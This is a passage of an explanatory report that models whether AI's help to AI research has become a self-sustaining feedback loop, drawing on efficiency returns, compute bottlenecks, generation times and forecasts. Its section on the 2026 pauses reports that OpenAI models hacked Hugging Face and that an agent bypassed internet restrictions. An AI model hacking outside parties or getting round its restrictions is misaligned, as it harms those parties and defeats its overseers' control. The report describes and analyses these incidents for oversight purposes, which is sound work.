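- The return to research is the percentage by which software efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises 1%. Software efficiency is the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model of given ability. In data up to about 2024, efficiency and effort both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1.
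- The gain in research effort is the percentage by which one more point on Epoch's capability index, ECI, raises research effort. Nobody has measured it well.
- The gain in capability is about 6.5 ECI points for each 2.72-fold rise in efficiency, or 4.5 points per doubling.

If the product is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one. With the other two numbers at 1 and 6.5, the product exceeds 1 only if one ECI point adds more than about 15% (1/6.5) to research effort.

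Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9%. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit in February 2025, when Anthropic launched its coding agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and take the fourfold gain from Anthropic's survey as the benefit now. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a fourfold gain is 9% per point, compounded. They expect that fourfold is too high, and a twofold gain would give only 4%.

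At 9%, the product is 0.56, so each point of capability produces a little over half of the next. Even so, in the model, feedback this strong would eventually make efficiency grow at least 2.3 times as fast as growth in people and computers alone would. The doubling METR found at Anthropic therefore doesn't show that feedback has become self-sustaining.

The estimate depends heavily on how fast software has been improving, for which Cunningham and colleagues list several published figures.

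| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Return to research | Gain in effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

In the last row, 9% would already be enough. But the table assumes that research effort still triples each year. Effort has probably grown faster lately, which would mean a lower return. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The estimate of 4.5 ECI points per doubling may also be too high. Before April 2024, ECI rose 8 points a year while effective computing power grew about 13-fold, or only about 2.2 points per doubling. Using that rate would raise the threshold from 15% to over 30%.

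An average over 16 points also hides any recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each would have added 19%, which is above the main threshold. Cunningham and colleagues accept that the gain per point is probably rising and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon. Their calculation supports "not yet", but much more weakly than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. Measuring the gain from each new model would give the most direct early warning, and companies could do this by giving similar research teams different models.

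### Doublings of software per doubling of research

Once AI does all the research, each doubling of software efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers, as in Ord's version of the Jones model. Whether progress speeds up or slows down then depends on the return to research. If doubling research input more than doubles efficiency, each doubling comes sooner than the last, but if it less than doubles efficiency, progress slows down.

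Suppose the return is 1.2, AI researchers don't duplicate each other's work, and efficiency first doubles in six months. Keeping that pace would take 1.78 times as many researchers after each doubling, but the company gets twice as many, so each doubling takes 11% less time than the one before. The doubling time falls to three months after a little over two years. With a return of 0.8, the company would need 2.38 times as many researchers, so each doubling would take 19% longer than the one before.

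Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put the return at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They guessed that after full automation there was about a 60% chance of more than three years' worth of AI progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years' worth. These are judgements based on rough data, and the range includes both slowing progress (below 1) and accelerating progress (above 1).

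Limited computing power is the most serious objection to the high estimates. However many AI researchers there are, they still have to test their ideas, and experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from four AI companies to estimate whether labour can replace experiments. It could in one version of their model, but not in the version that accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments. If the second version is right, a million more AI researchers might add little.

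Software may also run out of easy improvements in the parts where AI helps most. If two processes each use half of the computing power and AI improves only one, total efficiency can at most double. At the earlier pace of threefold improvement a year, a doubling equals less than eight months of progress. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. It would look like acceleration for a while, so a few quarters of fast progress cannot show that the feedback loop will continue.

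Better models also create feedback through revenue, which buys more chips and data. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) shows how such loops combine, so that several too weak to sustain themselves alone can do so together. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 86 times its revenue in the last quarter of 2024, so this loop is already powerful for one company. It is slower than the feedback from software research, though, because factories and data centres take years to build.

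### How long a round takes

Long training runs also limit the loop. A better training method helps research only after someone has used it to train a model, which can take months. Ord describes a partial answer from Eth and Davidson, which is that companies can use efficiency gains to shorten runs as well as to improve models. A three-month run could finish in six weeks if a new method needs half the computing power. But Ord expects that runs can't be shortened below some minimum length.

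Ord's proposal that companies report generation times applies especially to pre-training and reinforcement learning. Release dates are a poor substitute for generation times. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra, but its training may have started before GPT-6 Astra was finished. A useful report would give three dates for each model: when its training started, when researchers began to use it, and when training of the next model started. Researchers could then see whether generations were getting shorter or only overlapping more.

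OpenAI has used the time between AI generations as a danger threshold. The 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* rated AI self-improvement "Critical" if, for several months, each generational improvement took a fifth as long as in 2024, for example four weeks. This implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024.

The lower "High" level required AI to help each researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would have in 2024. According to therandomarchivist's *2027*, OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating. The rating fits OpenAI's survey, in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred its newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model. But a preference doesn't measure speed, and shorter generation times would be much stronger evidence of acceleration.

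*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that neither of the companies whose figures it discusses has proposed values for the newer automation metrics that would trigger limits.

### How the pauses of 2026 affect the figures

Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that one pause lasted two weeks and that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. In September, after another incident, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Anthropic also paused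 some higher-risk training for several weeks.

A two-week pause makes a four-month round about 12% longer, even if AI helps researchers as much as before. If six weeks were lost in a year, a true doubling of pace would look like a 1.8-fold rise. When training resumes, delayed models may be released close together and look like a sudden acceleration.

The pauses can also distort measures of automation. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices, up 62% from September. But September may have been unusually low, because the pause that month restricted tool use by the company's best models. OpenAI also recorded a 77% rise in working weeks spent on safety and alignment between January and September, and the growth was faster after the Hugging Face incident. If staff move from making models more capable to making them safer, progress in capability can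 slow while AI's contribution to research keeps growing.

Companies should therefore report progress per calendar month, which shows how fast technology is changing, and per month of active training, which shows how strongly AI progress feeds back into AI research. The two rates could differ for years if companies agreed to slow down, as Anthropic's chief executive has proposed.

### How forecasters read the signs

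Forecasters disagree about how much partial automation speeds up progress. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, released a new model that put full automation of coding about three years later than its previous model had, mainly because the group expected AI to speed up progress less before that point. By April 2026 the group was using a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months for AI time horizons (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*), and in a model of this kind a shorter doubling time gives an earlier date. In late November, therandomarchivist wrote that several leading forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

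In an August 2025 METR survey, experts gave a median chance of 20% that growth in effective computing power would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction, gave 8%. The lower forecast now looks too cautious because the top of METR's later range for Anthropic is about a threefold speed-up, though that range covers one company and uses a different measure. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. He sees more internal evidence than most forecasters do, but his company benefits if investors believe him.

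In 2020, forecasters on the platform Metaculus expected the first general AI system in about fifty years. By December 2024 they expected it in 2031, according to Benjamin Todd's *Shrinking AGI timelines* (2025). In July 2026 their forecast was slightly later, October 2032, although AI agents had taken over much of the coding at AI companies in the meantime. The forecasting question also requires a robot to assemble a model car, so faster AI research may not change the date much.

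The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives still later dates for artificial general intelligence. If it arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. A superhuman AI researcher could therefore arrive in 2027 without contradicting these forecasts, but the gap of about twenty years before AI mastered the remaining non-physical occupations would need explaining. Cunningham and colleagues offer one possible explanation, that AI might accelerate at tasks a computer can check while a shortage of data holds it back elsewhere.
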